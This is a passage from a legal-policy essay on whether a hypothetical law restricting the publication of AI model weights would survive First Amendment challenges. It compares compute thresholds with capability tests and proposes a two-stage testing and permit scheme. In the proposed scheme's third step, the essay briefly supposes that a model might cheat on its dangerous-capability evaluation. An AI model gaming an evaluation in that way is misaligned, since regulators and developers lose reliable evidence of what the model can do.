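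The capability version can accommodate this argument if testers run the same evaluation on the best public models and compare the results. The compute version includes no comparison with public models, so it could bar a large model that is weaker than one people can already download. Congress could add an exception, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for closed models weaker than the best open one, but applying the exception would require capability tests.

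A company could win on this ground by arguing only that the law is unconstitutional as applied to its own model. To have the entire law struck down, it would have to show under *Moody v. NetChoice* that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In the earlier example of 100 models, the compute threshold restricted 13 harmless models and 7 hazardous ones. A challenger would argue that 13 substantially outweighs 7, and a judge might disagree. Even then, the developer of any of the 13 harmless models could ask for relief for its own model.

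### Strict scrutiny and less restrictive tools

If a court applied strict scrutiny, the government would begin with its best premise, that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think *Holder* helps the government here because the Court did not require proof that the terrorist groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States.

The compute version would then very probably fail. The challenger would cite hazardous models below the threshold as evidence that the law does not seriously serve its stated interest, and would offer capability tests as a less restrictive alternative. The government could reply that tests miss dangers nobody has thought to test for, but that is not evidence that the particular model is dangerous. The government's weakest premise is that no milder rule would work.

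The capability version has a better chance, since it restricts a model only after evidence of danger. The challenger would need another alternative, most obviously staged release. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them once software companies had fixed the flaws the model can find. OpenAI used a form of staged release in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months.

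Staged release is a good alternative for some cyber risks, because defenders can use the extra time to repair software. It works less well for biological risks, because a few months may not be enough to develop a vaccine, let alone one for a pathogen that does not exist yet. The last stage is also as irreversible as immediate release. If a model is still dangerous after the delay, the developer must either release it anyway or withhold the final stage indefinitely.

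The milder rule also burdens some developers more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell access to their models through their own servers. A university laboratory that cannot afford to run its model for the public would have no practical way to offer the first stage, so the rule would keep its model from most users for months.

The challenger could argue that Congress has other tools, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers' orders, or punishing people who use a model in an attack. Neither would restrict what developers publish. The government would reply that attackers can evade order checks, and that the threat of prison may not deter someone willing to start a pandemic. These replies are reasonable, but the government would need evidence for them. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) points out that President Trump's June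 2026 order rejected mandatory licensing, so the government would also have to explain why voluntary review is inadequate.

The government can reduce the burden by restricting only the weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) consider openness separately for each part of an AI system, including its data, source code, weights and system prompts. A developer could still publish its methods and code if the government withheld permission to release the weights. This would help researchers who want to understand how the developer built the model, but not those who need to modify it.

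The government's weakest premise is again that no workable alternative exists, though it is much less weak here than in the compute version. A ban based on cyber tests would probably be vulnerable to the argument for staged release, while one based on biology tests would probably suffer more from the weak evidence that a high score leads to real harm. A ban would have the best chance of surviving strict scrutiny if it covered a model that had helped people complete dangerous laboratory work and had no publicly available equal, but no published trial has found such a model.

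### How far judges would defer on national security

The government would ask the court to trust its judgment about foreign enemies and weapons. The TikTok ruling helps the government, but the Court described its decision narrowly, so The Nation (2025) may have been too optimistic in calling the ruling very good news for the future of AI regulation.

*Holder* also helps the government less than Mark and Scher suggest. The plaintiffs wanted to train and advise particular terrorist groups, and the Court distinguished this from independent speech. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download is not working with a terrorist group, even if one later does. Mark (2025) calls the analysis in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* a starting point for future work.

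Developers' own warnings could make judges more willing to defer. In *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Forecast International doubts that a challenge to the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have succeeded, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made even excessive concern about AI and national security seem reasonable. A government defending the invented statute could quote similar statements from other companies, but these would be weaker evidence against a developer that never made such claims about its own model.

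A judge would be less likely to accept a security explanation without checking it if officials seemed to be punishing a company. In 2026 the government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively stopped agencies and contractors from doing business with it. A court blocked the sanctions while the case continued, according to *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply the June export controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that the defense secretary celebrated the order.

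Judges are also likely to defer more on some questions than on others. They know little about whether a hostile state would use a model in an attack, so they would probably accept a reasonable prediction by officials. A claim that a model passed or failed a test is easier to check, because the company's experts can repeat the test. Deference would do little to support a compute threshold unless officials explained why a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is more dangerous, which no government has done so far.

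### The permit as a prior restraint

Whatever the trigger, the company would also challenge the permit system. Its most ambitious argument is that the department refuses almost everyone, so the statute is in effect a ban on publication. If the court agreed, the government would have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War.

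Neither version would likely meet that standard. The government could show that publication is irreversible, but a FLOP count is not evidence that damage is certain or immediate. A failed evaluation comes closer because it identifies something dangerous the model can do, but the damage would still depend on someone downloading the model and using it in a successful attack.

Mark and Scher think a court would more likely treat limits on open release as a licensing scheme than as a flat ban, and a licensing scheme can survive if it has the safeguards they list. The challenger's weakest premise is therefore that the statute is a flat ban. Because the statute can keep a developer from publishing its weights anywhere, at any time, the government would have a weak argument that it regulates only the time, place or manner of speech and so does not need those safeguards.

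Both versions of the hypothetical statute fail the requirement of clear standards. Under the compute version, a developer can calculate whether its model exceeds 10^26 FLOP and so whether it must apply for a permit, but it cannot tell from the phrase "consistent with national security" whether it will get one. The capability version has the same defect, because a developer can tell what counts as failing the evaluation but not what would earn a permit afterward. The government's weakest premise is that this phrase is clear enough. A court would probably strike down both versions on this ground and might never reach the evidence on fit.

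Congress could avoid that result fairly easily by following Vagle's advice to build in First Amendment protections. The statute could require officials to grant a permit unless the government proves a specified danger, set a deadline of a few weeks for the decision, and let the developer appeal to a court. These changes alone would not reduce the number of models restricted, but they would make it harder for officials to favor one company over another.

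The federal government's current system has few of these features. Under Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review, the director of the National Security Agency, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the final decision on which models are covered (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that the order does not specify how much the public will learn about the classified tests.

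The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system whose coverage was unknown. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* urges the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a deployed model, including which capabilities trigger a review and how severe the problem must be, and asks Congress to put them into law. A permit requirement for publishing weights would almost certainly need such criteria, though a voluntary review can perhaps do without them.

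### A clear line or a close one

Weil and colleagues defend compute thresholds by comparing them to speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but governments still set speed limits. The comparison is a good answer to people whose only objection is that 10^26 is a round number. The Supreme Court was similarly untroubled by the one-third threshold in Texas's age-check law.

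The speed-limit analogy is less persuasive as a defense of a ban. A given car is more dangerous at 90 miles per hour than at 60, but a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP may be less dangerous than a better-designed one trained with a quarter as much. A driver can also slow down and still arrive, whereas a developer cannot reduce the compute that went into a finished model. Weil and colleagues call compute an excellent initial filter but recommend pairing it with capability evaluations, which track risk more closely.

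Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend compute on different grounds in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They argue that capability evaluations cannot be the primary trigger because such tests do not detect unknown ways a model could fail. A tester who checks for help with viruses and cyberattacks may miss a danger nobody has imagined, while a compute threshold covers the model anyway.

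Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a way to pause the training of very large models, and the argument makes more sense there because an untrained model cannot be tested. In a First Amendment case over a finished model, the same argument could hurt the government. Officials who say they restricted a model because they don't know what it might do are close to admitting that the harm is conjectural. Unknown risks justify examining a large model carefully, but if the examination finds nothing, they are a poor reason to forbid the model's publication.

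They also suggest using evaluations to adjust the compute threshold. For example, if models once needed 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one reaches it with 3 × 10^25, regulators could lower the threshold to the new figure. This would catch the more efficient models, but it would also cover many inefficient ones that fall well short of the score. Under a ban, each adjustment would restrict more harmless models to catch a few more hazardous ones.

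When regulators decide who must apply or be tested, a clear trigger matters more than a close fit, because developers need to know in advance whether they are covered and a mistake does them little harm. A close fit matters more when regulators decide who may publish model weights. A published test with a fixed pass mark is reasonably clear and fits reasonably closely, as long as regulators announce changes early enough for developers to plan around them.

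### Using compute to decide who tests

Congress could use each trigger for the decision it suits. In a two-stage design, compute determines which developers must test their models, and the test results determine which weights they may not publish. A revised version of the invented statute might work like this:

1. A developer that wants to publish a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP gives an approved tester access to the final weights. Regulators can also require tests of a smaller model if they have specific evidence that it is dangerous.
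2. The tester removes the model's safeguards and has 30 days to run the published evaluations. A developer whose model passes can publish immediately.
3. If the model fails, the developer can rebut the result, for example by showing that the model cheated on the test or that equally capable weights are already public.
4. The government can hold the weights for 60 days. To hold them longer, it must prove the danger in court, and the developer can appeal.
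5. Each restriction expires after six months unless the government renews it with new evidence. Regulators review the threshold and the tests every year.

Weil and colleagues suggest that Congress could limit what regulators can do in those reviews by stating the law's purpose in the statute and allowing updates to cover only the most advanced models or those that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a specified harm. They note that the final draft of SB 1047 provided for no updates except an adjustment for inflation.

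In the example of 100 models, the compute threshold alone restricted 20, 13 of them harmless. Suppose developers now have to test only those 20, and the tests flag 5 of the 7 hazardous models and 2 of the 13 harmless ones. The law then restricts 7 models, 2 of them harmless (29%, down from 65%). But it misses 5 of the 10 hazardous models, more than either trigger missed alone, because it restricts only models that exceed the threshold and fail the test.

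Congress could catch some of those missed models by lowering the compute threshold. Testing burdens a developer much less than a ban does, so a wider first stage is easier to justify. If a lower threshold covered 50 models, including all 9 that the capability test flagged in the original example, the law would restrict the same 6 hazardous and 3 harmless models as that test, but only 50 developers would have to test their models instead of 100.

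| Objection | What the two-stage design does about it |
|---|---|
| A compute threshold bans harmless large models | Mostly answers it, because those that pass can be published within weeks |
| A capability trigger makes every small developer run tests | Mostly answers it, because few small models need testing |
| Officials can refuse permits for any reason | Answers it if the pass mark, deadlines and court review are in the statute |
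| Equally capable weights are already public | Answers it if the developer can prove this, or when the restriction expires |
| Small hazardous models escape | Leaves it in place, though a lower threshold or designation by regulators would help |
| Tests miss some dangers | Leaves it in place |
| Written biology tests are content-based | Leaves it in place |

Rebuttal and appeal can correct a test that wrongly fails a harmless model, because the developer has good reason to complain, but nobody will appeal when a hazardous model passes. To catch those errors, regulators would need to repeat some of the passing tests with larger budgets or better tools, before publication and within the 30 days.

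The duty to test could face its own First Amendment challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold show that a disclosure duty's chance of surviving such a challenge can depend heavily on the level of scrutiny a court applies. The first stage would be easier to defend if developers only had to report their training compute and hand over the weights for testing, without publishing their own opinion of how dangerous the model is.

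A two-stage law limited to cyberattacks would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, because the tests resemble the harm and the results arrive quickly. A similar law for biology would be less certain to survive even under that standard, because the 60-day hold could easily end before experts agreed on whether the model was dangerous.
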